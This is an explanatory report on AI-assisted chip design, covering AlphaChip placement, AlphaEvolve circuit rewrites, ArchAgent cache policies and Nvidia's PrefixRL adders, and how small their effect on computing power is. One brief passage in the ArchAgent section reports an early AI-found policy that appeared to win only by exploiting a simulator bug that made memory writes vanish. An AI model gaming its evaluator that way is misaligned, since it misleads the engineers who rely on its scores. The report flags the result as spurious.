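# AI-assisted chip design as a compute multiplier, and the distance to physical limits

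## How chip design becomes computing power

AI-assisted chip design uses machine learning to do part of the work of designing computer chips. Engineers have used software for this work for decades because nobody can place billions of transistors by hand. More recently, AI systems have begun to choose where circuits go, rewrite the logic inside them and, in some recent projects, produce a whole design. Some of these chips train and run AI models, so an AI system can improve the hardware that its successors run on.

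The measured gains from AI-assisted chip design look far too small to raise the world's computing power fast enough to bring the physical limits on chips noticeably closer, though some forecasters think this could happen. The best known gain from chips in actual use is a 6.2 percent cut in wire length, the total length of the connections between components, which Google obtained with a system called AlphaChip. To judge how much such a cut matters, one needs to know how much of a chip's energy use or price it affects, and how fast chips were improving anyway.

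### From specification to data centre

Chip architects start from a specification of what the chip must compute, how fast, and within what limits of power and cost. They decide the broad structure of the circuit, design its components or license ready-made ones, and describe the behaviour of the whole in code called RTL (register-transfer level). RTL specifies what the circuits do with data at each tick of the clock, but not where they sit on the silicon. Some AI systems already propose rewrites of existing RTL that do the same job with less circuitry, and newer agents write RTL from scratch.

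Engineers verify the design as they develop it by simulating it, scanning the code for errors and formally proving that parts of the logic behave as intended. If an error reaches the finished chip, they cannot patch it as they would software, so an AI system's rewrite has no value until it passes these checks.

Physical design turns the RTL code into a chip layout. Software translates the code into logic gates, and engineers then use design tools to decide where each circuit sits on the chip (placement) and how the wires run. They design for one manufacturing process, following a kit of rules that the factory supplies. AlphaChip is used for placement, which suits machine learning because a program can score a candidate layout, for instance by its wire length, without building the chip.

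Tape-out is when the finished design goes to the factory. Reaching it takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Google put the first two generations of its AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), into service 27 months apart, and the next two followed at 15-month intervals.

The AI systems that place circuits and rewrite logic have finished their work by then, and slow physical production begins. The factory makes photomasks, which act as stencils, and prints the circuit onto silicon wafers in hundreds of steps. A second plant usually cuts up the wafers, tests the chips and packages the good ones, adding stacks of fast memory if they are AI chips. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates production from sales, it assumes a lag of 12 weeks for the logic chips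 and 8 weeks for packaging and memory. After that, the chips still need servers, racks, power and cooling.

A better layout does not improve chips already in place, but most of the world's AI computing capacity is new. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that pace about three-fifths of it is less than a year old. A design improvement made to every new chip would therefore soon be present in most of the world's stock.

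### Design, process and production

More computing power can come from better design, better process technology or more chips. Design gains come from changing the blueprint while the factory runs the same process. For example, engineers can shorten the wires or specialise the chip, which means building it for fewer tasks so that more of its circuitry and energy does useful work. Process gains come from making smaller or more efficient transistors, and even an existing circuit design benefits once engineers have adapted it to the new process. A second identical factory adds more chips of the same quality, which raises total computing power but not the work done per joule.

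The categories overlap, since designers plan each chip around the process they expect to use. Published accounts also divide them differently. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which sets out the argument that AI and chips could improve each other at an accelerating rate, groups design and process research as "chip technology" and treats only production separately. A claim about chip technology in that sense is much broader than one about AI-designed layouts, because it includes research at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, and at ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most complex machines in TSMC's factories.

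According to an Epoch AI analysis cited by IAPS, about 40 percent of the growth in computing power used to train AI models came from using more chips, 33 percent from training for longer, and only 27 percent from better chips. That 27 percent includes improvements in both process technology and chip design.

When factories are full, design has one advantage over the alternatives, because it gets more computation from each wafer without waiting for a new plant. But the rest of the supply chain still limits the gains. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* names high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged beside the processor, as perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025. A better layout of the processor's circuits would not have relieved that shortage.

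### Effective compute and the compute multiplier

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for how well it is used, so better chips or software count as more computing power. A training method that reaches the same result with half the calculation doubles effective compute, just as buying twice as many chips would. Gains from chips and software multiply, so chips that do twice the work, running software that needs a third of the calculation, give six times the effective compute.

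Software is currently improving much faster than any measure of chip efficiency. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year for leading models. After removing the decline in hardware prices and looking only at openly available models to limit the effect of competition, they estimated that algorithms improved about threefold a year.

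A compute multiplier is the factor by which a single improvement raises useful computation for the same energy or money. FLOP/J is the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) that a chip does per joule of energy, and FLOP/$ is the number that a dollar buys, which also depends on the chip's price. The two can change independently. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, cost six times as much as its P100 of 2016, yet Epoch AI estimates that it delivers seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Doubling the H100's price would have halved its FLOP/$ without changing its FLOP/J.

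### How a gain shrinks on its way to the total

Improvements usually touch one part of a cost. Call that part's share of the total *s*, and let the improvement cut it by a fraction *d*. The total falls from 1 to 1 − *s* × *d*. The same budget then buys proportionally more computation, so the multiplier is:

M = 1 / (1 − *s* × *d*)

Under this formula, the multiplier cannot exceed 1 / (1 − *s*), even if the improvement eliminates the part of the cost it targets (*d* = 1). If that part is half the energy bill, the maximum is 2.

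A hypothetical layout tool cuts the energy lost in a chip's wires by 10 percent. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) cite a 2004 study that found that wires used about half of a processor's dynamic power, the power it spends on switching. They think the share has probably risen since. If *s* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.1, and we ignore the power that leaks away when nothing switches, the chip's energy use falls by 5 percent and M is 1.053.

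That multiplier is for the chip alone, but other equipment in a data centre also uses power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, at about 40 percent of the power used in an AI data centre. Wires then account for half of that 40 percent, or 0.2 of the total, and M drops to 1.020. This slightly understates the tool's benefit, because chips that give off less heat need less cooling, which would also shrink some of the remaining 60 percent. The true multiplier for the data centre is therefore between 1.020 and 1.053.

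The gain is close to zero when measured in money. Ostrovsky points out in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that energy costs are small relative to hardware costs. Suppose electricity makes up a tenth of the operator's spending (again an invented number). The wires then account for 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.02, of spending, and M is 1.002. A tool that fitted the same computing power onto 10 percent less silicon would do better by this measure because it would lower the price of the chip. The energy figure still matters to an operator who has money to spare but cannot get a bigger connection to the grid.

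### How fast chips improve without any special help

How much a multiplier of 1.05 matters depends on how fast chips ordinarily improve. It would be a good result in a field that had made no progress for ten years, but chips have kept improving.

The best current estimate, from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), is that the energy efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs grows by 40 percent a year, doubling about every two years. Two sources from 2023 give longer doubling times. Ho and colleagues quoted 2.7 years for GPUs doing arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, a longer format than most AI work now needs. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gave 2.7 years for GPUs in general and 3.0 years for those built for machine learning.

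In its overview of AI chips, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI mixes the two figures, giving efficiency growth of 40 percent a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years in the same sentence. These are inconsistent, because growth of 40 percent a year doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, while a doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of 29 percent a year. The overview's own example falls in between. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a doubling every 2.5 years. Two years is still the better estimate, though an imprecise one, because it comes from the newest analysis devoted to the question and is based on the kinds of chip that run AI. Using 2.7 years instead would make every conversion of an energy gain into time about a third longer.

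Epoch AI divided the computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the dollars spent on them. It found that performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years (90 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). Performance per dollar barely rose until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The measure reflects pricing as well as engineering. It counts Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, including Nvidia's profit margin, but Google's TPUs at roughly what Google pays its suppliers, which makes TPUs look like better value. Epoch AI puts the doubling time since the early 2010s at about 2.5 years.

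Production is growing faster than either. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

| Yardstick | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency (FLOP/J) | 40 percent | about 2 years |
| Performance per dollar (FLOP/$) | 49 percent | 1.7 years |
| New AI computing capacity per quarter | 2.5-fold | about 9 months |

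Growth in computing capacity already includes gains in performance per dollar. If a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year and new capacity grows 2.5-fold, then spending on chips must be growing about 1.7-fold a year. This figure is rough because the two estimates cover slightly different periods, but it suggests that more than half of the growth comes from buyers spending more.

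All three yardsticks are based on peak arithmetic speed, but chips often do less useful work than that because an AI model has to wait for data from memory or another chip. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents, accounting for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A design change that speeds up data movement can therefore increase useful work by more than it increases peak speed.

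### Turning a multiplier into time

Suppose efficiency doubles every D years. After *t* years it has risen by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/D. Setting that factor equal to M and solving for *t* gives the time that ordinary progress would have taken to deliver the same gain:

*t* = D × log₂(M)

A multiplier of 2 is worth one doubling time of ordinary progress. The hypothetical layout tool has a multiplier of 1.053 for the chip, which is worth 2 × 0.074 years, or about eight weeks of ordinary progress in energy efficiency. Across the whole data centre, its multiplier is 1.020, which is worth three weeks. In money terms, the doubling time D is 1.7 years and the multiplier M is 1.002, so the tool is worth less than two days. A tenfold gain in FLOP/J is worth 6.6 years.

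These values assume a one-time gain, which keeps chips eight weeks ahead of where they would have been but doesn't speed up later progress. If AI tools instead improved efficiency by a further factor of 1.053 in every generation, and generations came 15 months apart as Google's did, the tools would add about 0.06 doublings a year to the 0.5 from ordinary progress. Efficiency would then double every 1.8 years instead of every 2. This estimate may count some of the gain twice, because Epoch AI's trends already include chips that AI tools helped design.

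## AlphaChip and the 6 percent wire-length reduction

AlphaChip is a real layout tool that shortens a chip's wires, as the hypothetical one did. Google says it has used AlphaChip's layouts in every TPU generation since 2020. In Trillium, the sixth generation, those layouts had 6.2 percent less wire than layouts by Google's engineers. The resulting energy savings equal at most about 13 weeks of ordinary progress, and more likely one to six weeks. Some researchers doubt that AI deserves credit even for that, because older software may produce equally good layouts.

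### How AlphaChip fills a block

Floorplanning is the part of physical design in which engineers decide where a chip's large components go. A chip like the TPU has dozens of blocks, each with its own job, such as memory control or arithmetic. A block contains macros, which are large ready-made components (mostly memory arrays), and up to millions of standard cells, the small logic gates that fill the space between the macros. Engineers place the macros first because a badly placed macro can force many wires to take detours.

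*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), the *Nature* paper that made AlphaChip famous, describes how people place macros. A designer arranges them with commercial software, waits up to 72 hours for it to evaluate the result, and tries again, often for months.

AlphaChip learns the task by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries many layouts and adjusts itself towards the ones that score well. It starts with an empty block divided into a grid and puts down one macro at a time. At each step a neural network assigns a probability to every grid cell where the macro could legally go. Once the last macro is down, a simpler program pulls clusters of standard cells into position as if the wires were springs. Only then does the layout get a score:

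R = −(wire length) − 0.01 × (congestion) − 0.01 × (density)

No wires exist at this stage, so the program estimates their length. For each group of pins that must be connected, it draws the smallest rectangle that contains them all and adds the rectangle's width to its height. Congestion measures how crowded the wiring would be, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. Every move before the last receives a reward of zero, so AlphaChip has to learn from the final score alone which placements helped. Mirhoseini and colleagues calculate that 1,000 clusters can be arranged on a grid of 1,000 cells in more than 10^2,500 ways, compared with about 10^360 for the game of Go.

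Where a macro belongs depends on what it connects to, so AlphaChip represents the block as a graph, with components as points and wires as lines between them, and processes it with a graph neural network. The network represents each component as a list of numbers. It combines the lists of two connected components to represent the wire between them, then updates each component's list using the average of its wires' lists. After several rounds, a macro's list reflects its surroundings in the circuit. Google's researchers first trained this network to predict the scores of 10,000 finished layouts, then built it into the system that chooses positions.

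AlphaChip was pre-trained for 48 hours on 20 blocks before being fine-tuned on each new block for up to six hours. In its developers' tests, 12 hours of fine-tuning gave better layouts than 24 hours of training from scratch. On Ariane, an open-source processor, the pre-trained version settled on a good layout more than 30 hours sooner than the version trained from scratch. How much pre-training mattered became one of the main points in the later dispute.

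### Google's figures for three TPU generations

Google DeepMind's 2024 blog post *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls AlphaChip's layouts "superhuman" and compares their wire length with that of layouts by the TPU physical design team. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports wire-length reductions of 3.2 percent for v5e, the first of the three generations, and 6.2 percent for Trillium. The tape-out dates and block counts come from Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean's *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), a reply to AlphaChip's critics. They write that the margin over human experts widened with each generation, which puts v5p between the other two.

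| TPU generation | Tape-out | Blocks placed by AlphaChip | Wire-length reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | August 2020 | 10 | 3.2 percent |
| v5p | September 2021 | 15 | between 3.2 and 6.2 percent |
| Trillium | October 2022 | 25 | 6.2 percent |

Each of these percentages compares AlphaChip with human designers on the same generation of chip, so they do not compound. Trillium's wires are 6.2 percent shorter than they would have been with human layouts, and the 3.2 percent from v5e does not add to that. Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* says that the company's researchers are still using AlphaChip to design the next generation.

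Google has not published most of the information needed to estimate a gain in computing power from these figures. It has not said which blocks AlphaChip placed, how much of the chip's area or wiring those blocks contain, or how long human designers spent on the layouts that AlphaChip beat. *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) points out that Google has reported no improvement in power, speed or area for any specific production chip. Google DeepMind says only that the layouts yield "higher-performance chips".

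According to Maginative's *Google DeepMind's AlphaChip Has Secretly Transformed Microchip Design with AI*, Trillium is 67 percent more energy-efficient than its predecessor, v5e. Since v5e already had AlphaChip layouts, AlphaChip could have contributed only through the increase in wire-length reduction from 3.2 to 6.2 percent. Even if wires used all of the chip's energy, this would be a factor of about 1.03 out of 1.67.

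### Converting wire length into energy

A wire on a chip stores a little charge, and the circuit must supply that charge each time the wire switches from 0 to 1. The energy this takes is:

E = C × V²

Here V is the voltage and C is the wire's capacitance, its capacity to hold charge, which is proportional to its length. A wire that is 6.2 percent shorter therefore takes about 6.2 percent less energy per switch. A bare wire's resistance also grows with length, so its delay grows with the square of the length, and cutting the length by 6.2 percent cuts the delay by about 12 percent. In practice, designers split long wires with small amplifiers called repeaters, which makes the delay roughly proportional to length. Shorter wires need fewer repeaters, which also saves energy.

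AlphaChip's 6.2 percent wire-length reduction makes *d* 0.062 in the multiplier formula, M = 1 / (1 − *s* × *d*). If all of the chip's energy went into the wires that AlphaChip shortened, *s* would be 1 and M would be 1.066, but no chip uses its energy that way. In the 2004 study cited by Ho and colleagues, wires accounted for about half of dynamic power, and with *s* at 0.5, M falls to 1.032.

Both values are based on the assumption that power follows total wire length. The *Nature* paper by Mirhoseini and colleagues allows a check, because it reports wire length and power for human and AlphaChip layouts of five blocks. Across all five, AlphaChip used 2.8 percent less wire and 3.8 percent less power. The power saving is larger than the formula predicts, but nearly all of it comes from one block, whose power fell by 12 percent and area by 16 percent. The other four together used 1.3 percent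 less wire and 0.9 percent less power. In two of them, wire length fell by 2.3 and 3.7 percent while power rose by almost 2 percent.

Five blocks are too few to establish how much power changes with wire length, but a larger set of layouts exists. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025) laid out three public processor designs with AlphaChip and with its rivals, then fully routed the wires and measured the power. The quality of AlphaChip's layouts is disputed, but the relationship between wire length and power can be studied regardless of which method did best.

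Shortening a chip's wires usually changes its power use very little. Cheng and colleagues compared AlphaChip with a commercial placement tool on three designs, each laid out in three manufacturing processes. Across the nine comparisons, the median saving was about 0.1 percent of power for each 1 percent of wire. On BlackParrot, a four-core processor, the commercial layout had 30 percent less wire than AlphaChip's but used only 3 percent less power. On Ariane, in a 45-nanometre process, it had 19 percent less wire but used 2 percent more power. The largest saving for each 1 percent of wire was just under 0.6 percent, on MemPool, a cluster of many small cores, where 14 percent less wire in a 12-nanometre process went with 8 percent less power.

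One likely reason is that total wire length counts every wire equally, while energy depends on how often each one switches. A long wire that rarely switches adds a lot to the total length but almost nothing to energy use. Moving the macros also doesn't change the wiring inside the memory arrays and logic gates. So the effective *s* for a better floorplan may be nearer 0.1 than 0.5, although the result for MemPool, probably the closest of the three designs to an AI accelerator, supports the higher value.

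| Effective share *s* | Multiplier M | Ordinary progress, if efficiency doubles in 2 years | If it doubles in 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (upper bound) | 1.066 | 10 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 0.5 (the 2004 study) | 1.032 | 5 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 0.1 (median of the public layouts) | 1.006 | 7 days | 9 days |

All of these rows apply the 6.2 percent reduction to the whole chip, but AlphaChip placed only 25 blocks. It did not shorten the wires between blocks or inside any blocks that people placed. If AlphaChip's blocks contained half of Trillium's wire energy (an invented figure, since Google has not published one), the figure in the middle row would fall to a little over two weeks. AlphaChip also doesn't reduce the energy the chip uses to fetch data from the separate memory chips beside it or to send data to other chips. This energy can be large, and a full energy model of a processor would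 include it.

The gain could be larger if shorter wires give signals time to spare. Engineers could then lower the voltage until the spare time is used up. Energy depends on the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage by 1 percent saves about 2 percent of the energy. They could instead use smaller, weaker gates to drive the shorter wires, and a change like this may explain why one block in the *Nature* paper shrank by 16 percent. Google has not said whether its engineers used the AlphaChip layouts in either way.

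### Timing, area and engineers' time

Shorter wires do not always make a better chip. The *Nature* paper also tested RePlAce, an academic placement program from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), whose layouts had less wire than AlphaChip's in three of the five blocks. In one of these, RePlAce used 13 percent less wire, but its slowest signal arrived 156 picoseconds late, compared with 68 for AlphaChip. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest signal allows, so the engineers would have had to fix that path or run the block at a lower speed.

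AlphaChip also beat the human layouts on all five blocks by that measure, but it did better on only two in the total lateness of all late signals. One block shrank, while area changed by less than 1 percent in the other four. Since a layout lowers manufacturing cost by saving silicon area, AlphaChip has probably done little for FLOP/$.

AlphaChip's effect on design time could be more important, and some readers thought so from the start. Soon after the *Nature* paper came out, a participant in an online discussion among AI forecasters guessed that such tools might raise training FLOP/$ by 10 percent in the first year, with the gain halving each year after that as the easy improvements ran out. The total gain would never exceed about 21 percent. That equals about six months of ordinary progress if performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, as it has recently, or about eight months at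 the longer-run pace of 2.5 years. Google's figures have so far risen instead, from 3.2 to 6.2 percent over two years, but they measure reductions in wire length, and even a 6.2 percent reduction provides far less than 10 percent more computation per dollar.

An engineer who had worked in physical design replied that the guess was too high and doubted that performance would rise even 1 percent. Better placement shortens the distance data travels across the chip, but processors already do other work while they wait for data. The engineer was excited about the time saved, because layout tools can run for a week before a designer learns whether an idea works, and companies employ hundreds of people on layout. But the engineer expected companies to use that time to try more designs rather than release chips sooner, partly because verification would take as long as before.

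Another participant thought faster design would matter most for custom hardware. If a custom chip could follow a new kind of AI model within days instead of years, the gain might be 10-fold to 1,000-fold on tasks that existing chips handle badly, and 2-fold to 50-fold on current tasks. A critic answered that graphics chips and TPUs gained their advantage by raising the share of transistors that do useful work. That share cannot pass 100 percent, and the critic thought less than a factor of ten remained. The participant largely agreed about existing tasks, putting TPUs within about a factor of four of the practical optimum, and expected the largest gains only for new kinds of model that still had to run on general-purpose processors. On either view, the large gains come from specialisation, and better floorplanning helps only by shortening one stage of the wait for a new chip.

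The time AlphaChip saves is uncertain. Mirhoseini and colleagues compare AlphaChip's six hours with months of human effort, but Markov objects that they left out the 48 hours of pre-training and never broke down the human time by stage. The human experts who laid out the public designs for Cheng and colleagues needed less than 12 hours for each.

### The dispute over older methods

AlphaChip's 6.2 percent reduction in wire length is relative to layouts by Google's engineers. Since 2022, critics have argued that AlphaChip should be judged against the best software that was already available, and that it does not outperform that software.

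AlphaChip's critics like to compare it with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Simulated annealing takes a complete layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps the changes that improve the layout, and early in the search it also accepts some that make it worse, to avoid getting stuck. A group inside Google wrote a paper in 2022 claiming that a well-built version of this method outperformed AlphaChip. Google declined to publish it, and Goldie and colleagues say an internal committee found that the paper's experiments did not support its conclusions.

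Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and their students at UCSD ran the first detailed outside test. Kahng later retracted the commentary he had written to introduce the AlphaChip paper in *Nature*. Google had released only part of its code in readable form, so the group had to reverse-engineer two missing pieces. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), the group found that simulated annealing, human designers and a commercial tool from Cadence generally did better than Google's system. Patrick Madden of Binghamton University later added the group's results to a chart of academic tools he had kept for more than 20 years. He found that Google's method needed 35 percent more wire than RePlAce on average, while simulated annealing needed 17 percent more, as Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* reports.

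Goldie and colleagues replied that the UCSD group had not really tested AlphaChip. They said the group had skipped pre-training, which was like judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game. The group had also used 26 processes to gather experience where the *Nature* team used 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16. On all four test blocks for which it had published training curves, it had stopped training before the system finished learning. The test chips used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, while Google's blocks were below 7 nanometres, where wiring becomes congested at lower densities. Madden's chart relies on the same runs, so it has the same weaknesses.

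These were fair objections to the 2023 paper, and Cheng and colleagues addressed most of them in their 2025 update. They started from the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, raised the number of experience-gathering processes to 256, and used twice the recommended amount of training. They also added 7-nanometre designs, including Google's own public version of Ariane. They still used 8 graphics processors, citing a paper by Google's researchers that recommends this set-up.

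AlphaChip still lost most of the comparisons. The table gives wire length in metres. The first two rows are estimates made before routing, because Google's public file lacks the information needed to finish the layout.

| Design | AlphaChip | Simulated annealing | Commercial tool | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Ariane, 7 nm | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| The same design, four copies | 3.89 | 3.42 | 3.05 | 3.83 |
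| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 33.2 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 25.9 |
| MemPool, 45 nm | 112.5 | 115.2 | 102.9 | 107.6 |

Simulated annealing also got better results on AlphaChip's own scoring formula in six of nine cases, so a poorly chosen formula cannot be the whole explanation. AlphaChip also used far more computing time. For BlackParrot, it took about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with about 900 for simulated annealing and fewer than three for the commercial tool. However, AlphaChip's layouts had less total signal lateness than simulated annealing's in six of the nine cases, and pre-training let it complete the four-copy Ariane, on which training from scratch had failed.

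Goldie and colleagues had also complained that the commercial tool in the 2023 tests was newer than their method and might have copied it. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran the tool's 2019 version on another 7-nanometre Ariane, and the resulting layout needed 13 percent less wire than AlphaChip's.

The update also weakens one of the critics' charges. Markov had accused the *Nature* team of failing to disclose that AlphaChip's preparation step used component positions from commercial software, and the UCSD group had found in its first paper that these positions shortened the wires by up to 10 percent. Goldie and colleagues responded with a test on one TPU block, where leaving out the positions made no real difference. A reader of the ACM article objected that this block was so sparsely filled that a bad floorplan would have been hard to find. But when Cheng and colleagues repeated their own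 experiment with the newer code, AlphaChip did about as well without the positions.

*Nature* also investigated the paper. In September 2023 its editors attached a note warning readers that others had questioned the paper's performance claims. According to Goldie and colleagues, a second round of peer review ended in April 2024 with an editor writing that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 the journal removed the note and published an addendum with more detail on the method. The editors had cleared the paper, but the addendum contains no comparison with other tools on public designs, which the critics had asked for. Markov thinks it resolves none of the major concerns.

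Goldie and colleagues say that Markov helped write the unpublished Google paper that his article reviews as independent evidence, that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he disclosed neither fact. The ACM, which published the article, has since added a notice that it is investigating the article's content and disclosures. Markov also cites fraud allegations from a former Google employee's lawsuit, which the two sides settled in May 2024. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct, and quote a Google investigator's sworn statement that the employee admitted having no evidence of it.

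The best evidence for AlphaChip is a blind trial Google ran in May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the finished layouts without knowing who or what had made them, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Human designers came second overall. Google says its software licences forbid it to publish a comparison that names the tools, and it has not released the blocks, so nobody outside the company can repeat the trial.

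Markov suggests that Google may use AlphaChip out of loyalty to its own product, on blocks where a mediocre layout does no harm. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd for a multi-billion-dollar project and say they worked for a long time to win the TPU team's trust. The rise from 10 blocks to 25 supports them, since engineers with a chip to deliver would probably not have kept adding blocks if the layouts had caused trouble. But it does not show how a well-run commercial tool would have done on the same 25 blocks.

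The two sides have tested different things. Cheng and colleagues have shown that on public processor designs, older methods usually match or beat AlphaChip with a small fraction of the computation. They have never had a TPU block to test, and their results don't contradict Google's 6.2 percent reduction. The full reduction is due to AI if human designers really were the best alternative on those blocks, as the blind trial suggests. But if a commercial tool could have shortened the wires just as much, Trillium would be equally efficient without AlphaChip, and the multiplier due to AI would be 1.

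## AlphaEvolve and other automated changes to circuits and caches

AlphaChip arranges components after engineers have fixed their logic. AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, can rewrite the code that describes the logic. Google now uses it regularly in TPU design but has published no figure for its effect on a TPU's speed, power use or size. Researchers have published figures for similar work on caches and adders, and for AlphaEvolve's changes to software. The gains are often large for one component but small for the whole system, so a big effect on computing power would require a great many such gains.

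### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that improves a program by guided trial and error. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that tests any candidate and returns a score. The search then repeats four steps:

1. It picks an earlier program from a database to modify, plus a few others as examples.
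2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, and a large language model (one of Google's Gemini models) proposes edits.
3. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
4. The new program goes into the database, where the search can pick it for further changes.

The database favours programs that score well but also keeps some that work differently, so that the search doesn't get stuck on small variations of one idea. Language models often propose code that fails, and the evaluator rejects it. The evaluator can run quick tests first, then run the tests that need more computing only on candidates that pass. Thousands of proposals are usually enough, so engineers can spend about 100 hours of computing time testing each one.

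AlphaEvolve works only where a program can evaluate the result. That suits circuit design fairly well, because existing tools can estimate a circuit's area and power and check whether two circuits compute the same function.

### The TPU circuit

Google's researchers used AlphaEvolve to look for ways to reduce the area and power of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit without changing what the circuit did. The circuit was written in Verilog, a standard language for RTL, and engineers had already optimised it heavily. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the new version was correct, and Google included it in a TPU then under development. Novikov and colleagues say that such a change must pass "robust verification methods", but they don't describe the methods.

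The AlphaEvolve paper says that the synthesis software, which turns RTL into logic gates, independently found the same improvement, so the multiplier due to AI may be 1, as with AlphaChip. The rewrite still gave engineers cleaner code earlier in the process. Google published no area or power saving for it.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as "a regular tool" for optimising the next generation of TPUs. In the same report, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, wrote that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon. He didn't identify the circuit or say how much it saves. The circuit may be the 2025 rewrite, although removing spare bits doesn't seem very counterintuitive.

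The report also credits AlphaEvolve with finding better cache replacement policies in two days, a job that used to take people months. It again gives no performance figure, but its wording closely follows a paper on a system called ArchAgent, which does report performance.

### ArchAgent's cache policies

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds data a processor is likely to need again, so that the processor doesn't have to fetch it from slower main memory. When the cache is full, a replacement policy determines what to discard. A simple policy called LRU (least recently used) discards whatever has gone unused for longest. Better policies are designed to predict which data the program will use next.

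Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, Google and Google DeepMind built ArchAgent on AlphaEvolve. It writes new policies, tests them in a processor simulator called ChampSim, and scores them by instructions per cycle (IPC), the number of instructions the processor completes in each tick of its clock. Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *ArchAgent* that, after two days of searching, one policy raised IPC by 5.3 percent over the previous best.

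The previous best policy on that test was SHiP. With prefetching on (the processor fetches some data before the program asks for it), ArchAgent's policy beat LRU by 8.2 percent and SHiP beat LRU by 2.9 percent. The 5.3 figure is the difference between those two results in percentage points, and the gain over SHiP is 5.2 percent.

| Simulated test, with prefetching | Best earlier policy, gain over LRU | ArchAgent, gain over LRU | Search time |
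|---|---|---|---|
| Google workloads, four cores | 2.9 percent (SHiP) | 8.2 percent | 2 days |
| SPEC 2006 benchmark, one core | 7.0 percent (Mockingjay) | 8.0 percent | 18 days |

ArchAgent made its largest gains on workloads that researchers had worked on least. Researchers have competed for years to design cache policies for SPEC 2006, and ArchAgent beat the human record there by only about 1 percent. Mockingjay, which held that record, was 9.5 percent slower than LRU on the Google workloads, so the existing policies were poorly suited to them.

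The search and the final test also used the same 11 Google workloads, though the final test ran them for longer, so other programs might benefit less. ChampSim does not measure area, power or clock speed, and the researchers had to check by hand that the policies were practical to build. One early policy seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3 to 4 percent only because it exploited a bug that made some writes to memory disappear.

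The simulated processors were general-purpose CPUs, not AI chips. If CPUs used a tenth of an AI data centre's energy (an invented share) and finished their work 5.2 percent faster at the same power, the multiplier for the data centre would be about 1.005.

### Nvidia's adders

Nvidia put AI-designed circuits into its chips before AlphaEvolve existed. *PrefixRL* (2022) describes how Nvidia researchers used reinforcement learning, the method behind AlphaChip, to design adders. To add two long numbers quickly, an adder must compute many carries at once, and there are a huge number of possible patterns for combining them. PrefixRL changes a pattern one node at a time. After each change, ordinary design software turns the pattern into gates and measures the area and delay, and PrefixRL is rewarded for any improvement.

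At the same delay, PrefixRL's designs took up to 16.0 percent less area than earlier 32-bit adders and up to 30.2 percent less than earlier 64-bit ones. Nvidia's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports circuits up to 25 percent smaller than those from a leading commercial tool. Training for 64-bit adders took more than 32,000 GPU-hours.

Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, contains nearly 13,000 copies of AI-designed circuits. Nvidia's example adder covers 31.4 square micrometres, and 13,000 circuits of that size would cover 0.41 square millimetres. If each were 25 percent smaller than the alternative, the total saving would be 0.14 square millimetres, less than 0.02 percent of the H100's area of about 814 square millimetres. The energy saving could be a larger share, because arithmetic circuits switch often, but Nvidia has published no figure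 for the whole chip.

### How 23 percent became 1 percent

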